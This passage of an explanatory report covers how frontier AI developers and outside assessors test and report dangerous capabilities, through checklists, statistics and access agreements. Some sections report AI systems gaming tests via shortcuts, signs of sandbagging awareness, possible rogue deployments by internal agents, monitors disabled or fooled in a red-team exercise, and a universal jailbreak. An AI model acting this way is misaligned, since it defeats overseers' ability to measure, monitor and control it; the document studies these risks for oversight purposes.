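Seven of the eight authors work at METR, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, the research institute GovAI or Stanford University, and the eighth, Tegan McCaslin, is an independent researcher. Luca Righetti, one of the eight, had already written a checklist for analysing reports on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear tests. The three lead authors each drafted a new version based on it, then combined their drafts. They asked 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and frontier AI companies for comments. Five people used a near-final version to grade two recent model reports, which helped the team find unclear wording.

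The checklist is designed to avoid questions that a company could answer with a vague sentence. It includes specific questions, such as what experience the question-writers had and whether anyone independently reviewed the answer key, rather than a general one about how the developer made the test. To keep the work manageable, many criteria need only a few sentences, and a three-page template has blanks for details such as the number of questions and the graders' qualifications.

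Version 1 covers benchmarks for chemical and biological capabilities. Many of its criteria would also suit uplift studies and red-team exercises, but they leave out things that matter in studies with human participants. An appendix gives early advice on uplift studies, drawn from interviews with people who have run them. Many interviewees doubted that participants' written plans show much about what they could do in a laboratory.

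All required information must appear in the model report itself. A report gets no credit for a human baseline that appears only in the benchmark's original paper. This makes reports longer, but readers do not have to search through other papers or guess whether an old baseline still applies to a modified test.

### The six groups of criteria

STREAM has 28 criteria in six groups. The laboratory troubleshooting test discussed earlier can illustrate what they add. The model answered 40% of the 120 questions correctly, and 12 biologists averaged 55%.

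Under the three criteria for **threat relevance**, the report should explain which capability the test measures and which threat model it informs, including the type of actor and the kind of misuse. It should give a sample question and answer, and explain what scores would be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability. A test may provide strong evidence in only one direction. For example, diagnosing a failed experiment on paper is easier than doing the experiment, so a very low score suggests the model would be a poor laboratory adviser, while a high score shows only that the developer needs harder tests.

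Nine criteria cover test construction, grading and scoring. The report should state how many questions there were, what form the answers took, who wrote the answer key and who checked it. Multiple-choice questions can give away the answer, and even expert-written keys contain mistakes. If people graded the answers, the report should describe the graders, their instructions and how often they agreed. If another AI model did the grading, the report should name it and state whether anyone compared its grades with those of experts. AI graders sometimes give higher marks to models from their own family.

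The three **model elicitation** criteria cover the version of the model tested, the safeguards in place during the test, and the prompts, tools and further training that the testers used. A model might score low because it refused many of the questions, and a user who jailbreaks it after release could get much better answers. The developer should therefore report whether the testers tried to get around the safeguards, and how hard they tried.

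Three criteria cover **model performance**. The report should give summary statistics, usually the average and the best score, because a single dangerous answer may be enough to do harm. It should also give a measure of uncertainty, the number of times the testers ran the benchmark, and results under different conditions, such as with and without a search tool. Reporting several conditions makes it harder for developers to pick only the one that suits them.

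Five criteria cover **baseline performance**. Three apply if people took the same test, in which case the report should describe the participants, their scores, and the time, resources and incentives they had. If the 12 biologists rushed through the questions unpaid and without internet access, their 55% would be too low a baseline and the model would look more dangerous than it is. The other two apply if there was no human baseline, in which case the developer has to explain why and offer another comparison. If a new model is compared only with earlier ones, each model may look acceptable beside the last while the absolute level of danger keeps rising.

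**Results interpretation** has five criteria. The developer should state its conclusion about risk, the evidence that led to it, and what results would have changed its mind. The blogger thezvi wanted the report on Mythos 5.2 to include this last item. The developer should also predict how much better the model may perform over the next three to six months as people find new ways to use it, and also over the next 12 to 24 months if the weights will be public. The remaining criteria cover how long safety staff had to consider the results before release and any important disagreements among them.

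No single test has to meet all 28 criteria, because some are alternatives. For example, the criteria about graders and missing baselines don't apply to a multiple-choice test with a human baseline, which leaves 20.

### Minimum and full credit

Each criterion has a minimum and a further requirement for full credit. The table gives one example from each group.

| Group | Subject of the criterion | Minimum | Added for full credit |
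|---|---|---|---|
| Threat relevance | What a score can show | Whether the test could give strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability | The relevant scores, the reasons for them, and whether the developer set them before the test |
| Test construction, grading and scoring | Agreement between human graders | Whether agreement was high | A statistic that measures agreement |
| Model elicitation | Prompts, tools and other methods | A list of the methods | A detailed description, including limits on time or length of answers |
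| Model performance | Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | The number of test runs |
| Baseline performance | People who took the test | Their number and qualifications | How the testers recruited them |
| Results interpretation | Time to consider results before release | A general statement | A rough figure, such as the number of days |

A report gets one point for a criterion if it includes the minimum and all or most of the rest, half a point if it includes only the minimum, and nothing if any part of the minimum is missing, however much other detail it gives. For example, a report that described how the developer recruited its 12 biologists but did not mention their qualifications would get no credit for that criterion.

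The half points reward honest but incomplete efforts, but McCaslin and colleagues consider a report detailed enough for independent scrutiny only if it fully satisfies every criterion. The points are also a crude measure because every criterion counts equally. A developer loses as much for failing to name the AI model that graded the answers as for failing to say whether the safeguards were on, so readers need to know which criteria a report missed as well as its total score.

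### Attestations for withheld details

STREAM does not require developers to publish hazardous information. They may black out parts of a sample question, as long as readers can still tell how difficult the question is. They may also withhold other sensitive details without losing points if they share those details with an independent party, such as a government AI institute, and include that party's attestation in the report.

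In the troubleshooting example, the developer might not want to publish the prompts that produced the best answers. It could instead give them to the UK AI Security Institute, and the report could include the institute's statement that it had read the prompts and considered the elicitation thorough. Under the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, the public might learn only that the developer had spent 200 hours on elicitation.

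The value of an attestation depends on what the third party examined and was free to say. STREAM does not set a minimum amount of time or access for the review, and the developer can choose whom to ask. For methods of getting around safeguards, a footnote requires only that the developer has shared the details with at least one third party. Readers learn much less from this than from an attestation, since the third party may not have had time to check the details or may disagree with the conclusions.

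### Good reporting of a bad test

STREAM grades how well a developer reports a test, not how good the test is. A developer could get top marks for fully describing a test that asked a model ten easy questions and used undergraduates as experts. A company that gave its safety staff a single day to consider the results would get full credit for saying so. McCaslin and colleagues therefore warn against using the standard to decide whether a model is safe.

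This limit makes grading easier, because people can often agree on whether a report gives the number of questions even if they disagree about how many are enough. A developer that has to admit it used ten questions and one day of review may also test more thoroughly next time. But someone with expertise still has to read the report and notice that the test was weak.

Medicine has a similar checklist in CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting randomised clinical trials, in which researchers assign patients to treatments by chance. Doctors who read about a new drug need to know how the researchers assigned the patients and how many dropped out, because problems with either can make a useless drug look effective. A trial can follow the guidelines and still be too small to settle anything, but readers will be able to see that. Checklists are harder to enforce in AI, because developers publish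 their own model reports, whereas a medical journal can refuse to publish a trial without a completed checklist.

### Guidance from government institutes

Governments have offered more general advice that applies to many kinds of AI evaluation. In January 2026, the US standards institute NIST released a draft, NIST AI 800-2, on automated benchmarks, which are tests that a computer can run and score. According to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026), the draft is voluntary guidance, mainly for technical staff at organisations that evaluate AI systems. It covers choosing a benchmark, running it, and analysing and reporting the results.

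Smith (2026) summarises the advice in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI*. Evaluators should start by writing down what they want to measure and how they will use the results. They should think carefully before giving a model internet access, because it may look up the answers. When they report a score, they should include its uncertainty and avoid claiming more than the benchmark can show. A high score on written virology questions, for example, does not show that a model can guide someone through a virology experiment.

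According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), NIST also advises evaluators to consider publishing results for individual questions as well as the total, and lists the release of transcripts as an emerging practice. Publishing these details would help readers find scoring mistakes, but transcripts of a hazardous biology test could not be public.

The Princeton researchers' main criticism is that average accuracy hides how reliable a system is. Two models might each answer 70% of the questions correctly, but one fails the same 30% every time while the other fails a different 30% on each run. The researchers recommend repeated runs to tell such models apart, and used five runs per task in their own study of 14 models. The distinction also matters for misuse, because a user who can recognise the right answer could keep asking the second model until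 it gave it.

A second NIST draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* from July 2026, covers public documentation of models and datasets. Amironesei and Dunietz (2026) expect public documents to contain less than those for regulators, customers or a company's own staff. They ask developers to give readers enough detail for their purposes but leave out private, proprietary or irrelevant information. The draft does not cover the filters around a model, because Amironesei and Dunietz consider documentation practices for whole AI systems less mature. This is a serious limitation for safety reports, since a developer may be relying on those filters to make a capable model safe to release. STREAM requires developers to say which filters were active during each test.

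The institutes also work together through the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which has ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. Its members met with industry and technical organisations in San Diego in December 2025 to discuss automated evaluations, and NIST (2026) says the early consensus from the meeting reflected much of its own work. In July 2026 the network published *Best Practice*, its advice for third-party evaluators.

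The network's document is most detailed on elicitation. It says evaluators should divide the questions into three sets. The first, perhaps two to five questions, is for seeing how the model behaves. The second, typically 70–80% of the questions, is for improving prompts and settings. The rest are for the final score, and evaluators should not look at them until then. Otherwise they may find a prompt that happens to suit those particular questions, and the score will overstate what the model can do.

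Evaluators should also record which settings they tried and rejected, whether the safeguards were on, and which company's servers ran the model. They should keep complete logs of the model's answers and of any AI grader's decisions. If the model's output mentions that it seems to be in a test, evaluators should report this and discuss how it might affect the results. The document does not cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator can follow all of it and still have no agreed way to decide whether a score indicates danger.

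### Canada's three audiences

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), a member of the same network, recommends in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that evaluators be as transparent as possible by default. At a minimum, they should explain the purpose of the test, the method, the model and its settings, the limitations, and any conflicts of interest. Disclosing conflicts of interest would tell readers, for example, whether an outside tester has a commercial relationship with the developer.

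ISED also lists three kinds of information that evaluators may need to withhold: datasets with dangerous content, attack methods that would help malicious users, and test questions that could end up in the training data of later models. For the test questions, it suggests keeping a large share private and comparing a model's scores on the private and public ones. A model that does much better on the public questions was probably trained on them.

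Different audiences should receive different amounts of detail. The public should get enough to understand the results without learning how to misuse the model. Trusted actors, such as governments and independent oversight bodies, may receive more sensitive information under suitable controls. Developers may need the full findings so that they can fix vulnerabilities.

These audiences resemble the Frontier Model Forum's tiers, but ISED starts from openness instead of the Forum's precautionary rule. When a team cannot agree on whether a detail is hazardous, ISED asks for careful analysis of what someone could infer from it and leaves the decision to the evaluator, rather than telling the team to keep the detail secret. Its advice also applies beyond biology.

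### What 83 correct answers out of 100 can show

ISED recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model answers 83 of 100 questions correctly, which gives a 95% confidence interval of 74% to 89%. The 100 questions are a sample of those the testers could have asked, and the model might have scored higher or lower on a different sample. The interval is a range of underlying success rates that fit the observed score reasonably well.

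A standard formula, which the statistician Edwin Wilson published in 1927, reproduces these figures. If $p$ is the share of correct answers, $n$ is the number of questions, and $z$ is 1.96 for a 95% interval, the two ends are

$$\frac{p+\frac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}$$

With $p = 0.83$ and $n = 100$, this gives 0.818 ± 0.073, or about 74% to 89%. If a second model gets 87 right, the formula gives 0.856 ± 0.066, or about 79% to 92%. Any underlying rate between 79% and 89% is consistent with both scores.

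Overlapping intervals do not always mean that a difference is due to chance, so an interval for the difference itself is a better check. The second model is four percentage points ahead. If each model had answered its own random set of 100 questions, the 95% interval for its lead would run from about −6 to +14 points, so the first model could easily be the better one.

In practice, both models would probably answer the same 100 questions, which makes the comparison more precise, but a four-point gap is still too small to rank them. The evidence for the second model would be strongest if it got everything right that the first did, plus four more questions. Even then, if the models were equally good, each of those four questions would be equally likely to favour either model, and the chance that all four would favour the same one is one in eight. Researchers usually want a chance below one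 in 20 before they call a difference significant.

If each model answered a separate random set of questions and the percentages stayed the same, each set would need about 610 questions before the interval for the difference excluded zero. Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery benchmark has 1,829 items, so the eight-point gap between Mythos 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is far too large for the choice of questions to explain, as long as the items are reasonably independent.

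The same calculation can affect a safety decision. In the troubleshooting test, the model answered 48 of 120 questions correctly, which gives an interval of about 32% to 49%, entirely below the 55% threshold. If the testers instead followed the network's advice and used five questions for exploration and 85 for tuning, they would have 30 left for the final score. With 12 of those correct, the model would still score 40%, but the interval would be about 25% to 58%, which includes the threshold. The developer would need more questions to keep the final test separate from exploration and tuning and still determine whether the model is below the threshold.

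An interval like this accounts only for the choice of questions. A model's answers also vary from one run to the next, and STREAM's sample report gives an interval based on ten runs of the same benchmark. STREAM lets evaluators choose the measure, so the 95% intervals in two reports could measure different things. NIST has published a more advanced statistical method for measuring uncertainty, which it tried on 22 models and three benchmarks. But no interval can correct for a poor prompt, an error in the answer key or questions that the model saw during training.

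### Evaluation Cards, a common format for results

Even well-reported results are hard to compare if they are scattered across model reports, research papers and company blogs. The same model may appear as "gpt-4" in one source and "OpenAI GPT-4" in another, and two scores under the same benchmark name may come from different sets of questions. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) presents a common format and a website that collects results from existing sources.

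The format is based on a review of 52 papers and was tested in interviews with 12 evaluators, engineers and policy specialists. Each score has a path with up to five levels: a family of benchmarks, a collection that includes several benchmarks, the individual benchmark, a part of it, and the scoring rule. For example, a reader can trace GPT-5's score of 0.994 on "MATH", reported by the firm Artificial Analysis, to accuracy on the advanced questions in a version called MATH-500.

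The website adds four kinds of information to the scores:

- whether basic settings needed to repeat the test are available, such as the limit on the length of answers;
- how much of the wider documentation exists, including the purpose and known limitations of the benchmark;
- whether the developer or someone else reported the score;
- whether different reports of the same result disagree, and how their methods differed.

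Readers can choose between two views of the same record. The research view might list a missing setting by its technical name. The summary view, meant for regulators and other non-specialists, would show a plain-language note that nobody has documented how the testers prompted the model.

Evaluation Cards use software to gather information that is already public, whereas STREAM depends on developers filling in a new form. Reuel and colleagues argue that such forms duplicate work and that few people have adopted earlier ones. Their software cannot recover unpublished information, and most of the results in their collection lacked at least one basic setting. The cards show what is missing but give no grades or pass marks, so readers must decide how much a gap matters.

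The warning about conflicting scores is also fairly crude, because it appears when reports differ by more than 5%, regardless of how many questions were in the test. Scores of 83 and 89 out of 100 would trigger it, although chance could easily explain the difference. On a benchmark with several thousand questions, a 4% difference could be well beyond chance but would not trigger it.

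## The independent assessment approach: outside testers who publish their own findings

Even a complete model report comes from the company that wants to release the model. Supporters of independent assessment want people outside the company to test the model too, or to check the company's reasoning, and then publish their own conclusions. According to Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, keynote speaker Rumman Chowdhury argued at a Stanford workshop that letting companies set and mark their own tests can bias the results.

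Outside assessors can also judge details that are too hazardous or commercially sensitive to publish. Under STREAM, they do this by attesting to particular details in the developer's own report, whereas an independent assessor writes a separate report. How far readers can rely on that separate report depends on what the assessor saw, who paid the assessor, and whether the developer could change or block the text.

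### AEF-1 and SecureBio's practices

AEF-1 is the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for this kind of work. Transluce promised a new standard for independent evaluations on its event page for the association's San Diego launch, *AI Evaluator Forum*, and listed speakers from METR, SecureBio, RAND and several other research groups. These organisations would have to follow such a standard themselves, much as the Frontier Model Forum's members write guidance for their own reports.

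The AEF-1 standard covers access and resources, conflicts of interest, analytic autonomy, transparent methods and results, and the protection of sensitive information. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, helped write the standard and has published an account of how it meets each part.

SecureBio tests a version of the model as close as possible to the one the public will use. It also requests a version without safety filters or safety training. If the developer refuses, SecureBio says in its public report that it did not have enough access to judge.

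SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of an assessment and does other assessments for free. It discloses whether each assessment was paid for and never accepts money that depends on the results. It chooses its own methods, writes its own conclusions, and does not let developers control its research. Developers see the report before publication so that they can point out confidential business information.

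The strictest rule covers redaction. SecureBio removes information hazards and protected intellectual property, but a developer has no authority to remove a result because it is unfavourable. If SecureBio redacts something, it tells readers whether the redaction materially affects the conclusions.

Suppose the developer in the laboratory troubleshooting example reported a score of 40%, against a threshold of 55%, and the model then scored 62% on SecureBio's own questions. The developer could ask SecureBio to black out a trade secret about the model's training, but not to leave out the 62% score.

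SecureBio also withholds a private set of tasks from developers and, as ISED suggests, compares models' scores on those tasks with their scores on the tasks it has shared. For its other private tests, it gives developers overall scores but no solutions, so that they cannot train a model to pass particular questions. These practices go beyond AEF-1. So does SecureBio's policy of publishing its own report or statement alongside the company's when disclosure is appropriate, which makes it easier to catch a company that quotes only the reassuring parts of an assessment.

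### Outside assessment "where appropriate"

Developers have been more cautious. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes how its member firms use outside assessors "where appropriate", to complement internal safety work rather than replace it. The report does not set requirements.

It gives outside assessors three possible jobs. In confirmation, they check the developer's own work, for example by rerunning the 120 troubleshooting questions or asking whether the questions measure laboratory skill or just general knowledge. They may also review the whole argument from the test results to the decision to release. In a robustness assessment, they use their own methods, which may uncover a danger the developer's test could not detect. In supplementation, they provide expertise or staff that the developer lacks.

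Only a robustness assessment would be likely to produce the second score of 62%. An assessor who repeated the developer's test exactly would probably get close to 40% again and would repeat any mistake in the method. The Frontier Model Forum suggests that confirmation may be enough for a model far from a dangerous threshold, but that a model near or above one might also need independent methods.

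Developers first learn how close a model is to a threshold from their own tests. A developer that elicits a model's abilities badly may conclude that the model is far from the threshold and needs only a light check. The developer would then be less likely to ask for independent testing, even though its poor elicitation makes that testing more necessary.

The report gives practical reasons for restraint. Few organisations can do the work securely, full replication takes a lot of time and computing power, and assessors use different methods, which makes their results hard to compare. These are good reasons to choose assessments carefully, but not to leave the choice to the developer alone.

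### OpenAI's advice to assessors

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) gives more detailed advice on the testing itself. It asks evaluators to state whether they want to find the most a model can do, compare models, or test safeguards. That aim affects the choice of harness, meaning the scaffolding around the model. Comparing models fairly may require the same harness for every model, while finding the most a model can do requires the strongest credible harness.

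The budget of tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) can matter as much. When the UK AI Security Institute raised the limit on a set of hacking tasks from 10 million to 100 million tokens, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising. OpenAI says evaluators should describe such a score as performance under that budget, not as the most the model can do.

Evaluators should also read samples of the model's work, because a score alone can overstate what the model can do. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete software tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had got credit for some tasks by using shortcuts in the test. Without that credit, the estimate fell to about six hours.

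A model might also deliberately underperform, which testers call sandbagging. Apollo Research, another outside assessor, gave GPT-5.5 reason to believe that high scores could block its release. The model still answered correctly, but in 52% of the samples its reasoning showed at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test, compared with none in a control condition. A report that left out that figure would make the correct answers look more reassuring than they are.

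Most of this advice would help an assessor find more danger in OpenAI's models, so it is hard to dismiss as self-serving. Some of it also suits the company, though. The playbook asks evaluators to run at least a baseline through Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and warns that too large a budget can exaggerate a weakness in the safeguards. It does not discuss whether assessors need OpenAI's permission to publish.

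OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (November 2025) published excerpts from the company's agreements with outside assessors, which required them to submit any publication for written approval. OpenAI said that it reviews texts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpts do not limit its grounds for refusing approval to those two.

The agreement defined confidential information broadly, to include the assessor's own work and the agreement's terms. One excerpt exempted non-commercial research based on the version of a model that OpenAI had released publicly. That exemption has limited use because the most informative tests often use a version with fewer safeguards, which the public never gets.

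In practice, OpenAI has approved publications, including METR's report on GPT-5 and Apollo's on o1, and SecureBio has published its own report on GPT-5.5. But readers cannot tell from approved reports how often a company refuses approval, or how often assessors soften their wording because they expect a refusal.

### Frontier AI auditing and its four assurance levels

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose something closer to a financial audit. Auditors with deep access to confidential information would verify a developer's claims about safety and security and judge its practices against relevant standards. They would look at the whole company, including things that a test of one released model can miss, such as models the company uses only internally, its protection against theft, and how it makes safety decisions.

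The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell readers how much confidence an audit can give:

- **AAL-1** is the best of current practice. Auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly draw conclusions about a particular system. The proposal recommends it as a starting point for all frontier AI.
- **AAL-2** gives auditors more confidential information, makes them less dependent on the company's statements, and covers risks across the company. It is the near-term goal for the most advanced developers.
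- **AAL-3** would take still less on trust, but is not yet technically or organisationally feasible.
- **AAL-4**, also not yet feasible, would let auditors rule out any deception by the company serious enough to affect their conclusions.

Even AAL-2 therefore leaves some room for a company to deceive its auditor. The levels are useful because "independently audited" could otherwise mean anything from a few hours of reading documents to months of work inside the company.

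Brundage and colleagues also want audit findings to lapse when their assumptions stop being true. If an auditor approves a model's safeguards in March and the company gives the model a new browsing tool in April, that conclusion may no longer apply. To protect auditors' independence, they recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

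They favour auditing because publication alone is not enough, since many important details should stay confidential and take expertise to interpret. Ajeya Cotra of METR agrees that outsiders should check companies' claims, but thinks talk of "auditing" is premature. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and that companies rarely make claims precise enough for anyone to verify or refute. An AI auditor would often have to rely on personal judgement, whereas a financial auditor can compare a company's accounts with established rules.

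Cotra therefore wants much more of the evidence to be public, so that other researchers can challenge those judgements and work towards real standards. This argument is persuasive for the risk of losing control of AI, where experts disagree about what the evidence means. It is less persuasive for a working jailbreak or a biological threat model, because the details could help an attacker and a competent auditor can confirm that the jailbreak or threat model exists.

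### METR's pilot with four companies

METR has tried a version of company-wide assessment. Its *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) set out a plan to assess each developer periodically instead of testing individual models at release. In February and March 2026, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to confidential information about how they used those models.

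METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the results, which METR published in May. AI agents working inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. They could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

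Some of the evidence could only have come from inside a company. A METR researcher spent several weeks at Anthropic playing a misbehaving AI agent, and disabled or fooled the existing monitoring software with modest effort. But if the monitors had also covered the researcher's notes and brainstorming, they would have caught the plan almost immediately. METR concluded that current models, which have to reason in writing about hard tasks, would find it very difficult to do the same. Without these details, a reader would be too alarmed by the monitors' failure or too reassured by the fact that companies monitor their agents.

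The terms of publication were fairly strong. METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies could decide which of their confidential evidence appeared in the public version. By METR's own account, reproduced in backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*, the companies had no editorial control. *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, from the campaign group Secure AI Now, argues that Congress should require assessments of this kind.

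A company could still weaken the public argument by withholding the facts behind it, but it could not rewrite METR's conclusion. This made the pilot more independent than an arrangement where the developer approves the text.

### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR (2026) found in May that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about AI systems that automate research. METR published its original review and an updated one that anticipated revisions to Anthropic's report, so readers could see what the criticism had changed.

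Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) covers misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic claims that its models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities, that the misbehaviour it knows about is unlikely to do great harm, and that its safeguards would probably stop a catastrophe.

Much of the last claim depends on monitoring. A security blogger's post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes that Anthropic acknowledges in the public version of the report that its monitoring has gaps in coverage and can be switched off in simple ways. Anthropic described the specific weaknesses only in the confidential version, because it did not want them in search engines or in the training data of future models. This precaution is sensible because a model that learned about the weaknesses might exploit them.

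It also meant that METR and the public had different evidence. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes read the confidential version for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July 2026. But they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, not to the safeguards or the alignment training, and they called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also doubted that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

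The withheld examples led the outside testers to think that the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This did not change their overall estimate, but it affects what to expect from later models. Safety that depends on a model being too weak to do much harm will not last as models improve. Someone who read only the public report would have had more reason to expect the monitoring to keep those later models safe.

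Anthropic had the right to veto this review or redact any part of it, but did neither. Jurkovic and colleagues say that Anthropic's comments led only to minor changes and did not alter their conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing the criticism to be published. But readers see only the reviews that Anthropic doesn't veto, so they can infer little from one published review about how the company would treat a more critical one.

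In November, METR published a much deeper investigation into how far AI speeds up Anthropic's own research. According to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*, METR interviewed employees and analysed internal data that the company provided over about 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and guessed that this was mainly because Anthropic was using AI in its research.

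METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but METR thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, and METR could tell readers when Anthropic had done so and whether a finding depended heavily on the redacted information.

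According to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Anthropic used that right to remove the analysis of possible bottlenecks, and METR said the redactions covered some of the findings that had most influenced its view of the risk. The public therefore knows METR's conclusion and that part of the argument is missing. That is better than an undisclosed omission, but other researchers cannot check whether METR weighed the bottlenecks correctly.

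### Assessors inside the companies

Anthropic had promised METR more freedom before the October and November reviews appeared. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team would have access similar to an employee's. Much like supporters of auditing, the company reasoned that some of its safety information would help malicious actors or competitors, so it wanted outsiders to study the information and publish reasoned conclusions.

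UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, says that the six researchers have company laptops and office space, and that Anthropic encourages staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Anthropic has given up the right to block METR's reports. It may ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data, legally privileged information and details of model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

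This is the top level of a three-level system. Assessors at the middle level receive less information but can also publish without approval. Those at the lowest level, including SecureBio, do narrower reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish. That requirement could weaken SecureBio's rule on unfavourable results, since a company that cannot delete a bad score may still be able to block the whole report.

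OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, quotes Apollo's account of its terms. A team of six will work within OpenAI for four months, examining whether models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but may not ask for a finding to be removed simply because it is unfavourable.

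thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that OpenAI has not kept a promise by its chief executive, Sam Altman, to give embedded evaluators the access of an employee. OpenAI instead provides the resources that it considers each assessment to need. The difference matters because an employee may come across a problem that nobody thought to put on a list.

The published terms differ a good deal:

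| Arrangement | The developer's power over publication |
|---|---|
| OpenAI contract excerpts, November 2025 | Must approve any publication in writing |
| METR's pilot, early 2026 | Decides which confidential evidence to release; no editorial control |
| METR's review of Anthropic's misalignment argument, October 2026 | May veto the review or redact any part |
| Lowest level of Anthropic's system | Must give permission to publish |
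| METR's team inside Anthropic | Cannot block reports; may request redactions in narrow categories |
| Apollo's team inside OpenAI | May request redaction of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded assessors also need employees willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Associated Press gave both sides' accounts in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). The company said an investigation had found violations of its policies on sensitive information, which it called a breach of trust. It denied dismissing them over safety concerns or for speaking out.

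The researchers reject that explanation and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests ahead of safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how he communicated with METR, and that such communication was part of his job. All three worried that the company's messages about the dismissals had made colleagues afraid to disagree openly about safety.

Both accounts could be partly true. A company can have good reasons to control how confidential material is shared outside it, and a researcher can have good reasons to tell an assessor something that managers would prefer to handle slowly. Outsiders cannot settle this without knowing what the three shared and what the rules allowed. Meanwhile, employees who are unsure what they may share may decide to tell METR only what a manager has approved.

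thezvi's *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken* notes that David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned the same week as the dismissals and publicly criticised the industry's safety culture. He argued that better rules will not be enough if the people applying them do not take safety seriously.

The November agreement bars Apollo from publishing what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. The rule protects readers from rumours, but it may also keep an employee's true statement out of a report if OpenAI will not confirm it and no document supports it.

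### Testing by governments

Government institutes are also outside testers, and can draw on classified knowledge that companies and non-profits lack. OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* describes testing partnerships with the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute. OpenAI says the institutes' work on frontier capabilities and on safeguards against biological misuse led to concrete improvements in its systems.

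The public sometimes learns what such tests found. When the UK institute tested GPT-5.5's safeguards against hacking requests, its experts found a universal jailbreak, a single technique that worked on every malicious request OpenAI had given them. They also used Codex to build a harness that applied the jailbreak throughout long tasks. Readers can learn that skilled attackers could defeat the safeguards in that test without learning how to do it themselves.

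The US government's expectations are harder to examine because, as Nolan reported, the White House has kept its AI rulebook private. Officials may have good security reasons. But outsiders cannot tell how demanding the expectations are when a company says it has met them, and smaller developers cannot prepare to meet them.

### Staff, money and consent

Critics doubt that the current assessors are strong enough for the job. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not a meaningful check because it is too small, too close to Anthropic and dependent on access that the company can withdraw. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with similar ties would probably have to step aside.

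Gyges wrote in September, before METR published its October and November reviews. While Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, METR said that the company's models might already have crossed a warning threshold, so METR was evidently willing to publish unwelcome findings. The reviews do not resolve the objection about access, because an assessor that wants to be invited back has a reason to be careful about what it publishes, however honest its staff are.

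The team's small size is a more straightforward problem. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security specialist Jacob Krell points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners, with rotating staff and decades of experience. Six people at an AI company would spend much of their time keeping up with internal documents. John Strand, who owns another security firm, calls the arrangement exactly the kind of oversight people have been asking for. Both can be right, as long as nobody treats six researchers' findings as a check on everything Anthropic does.

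Assessors have different ways of avoiding financial dependence. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* says the organization takes no payment for this work, though companies give it free access and tokens, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. Donors cover its costs. OpenAI offers to pay all its assessors and never makes payment depend on the result, but an assessor that relies on repeat business may still worry about losing the next contract.

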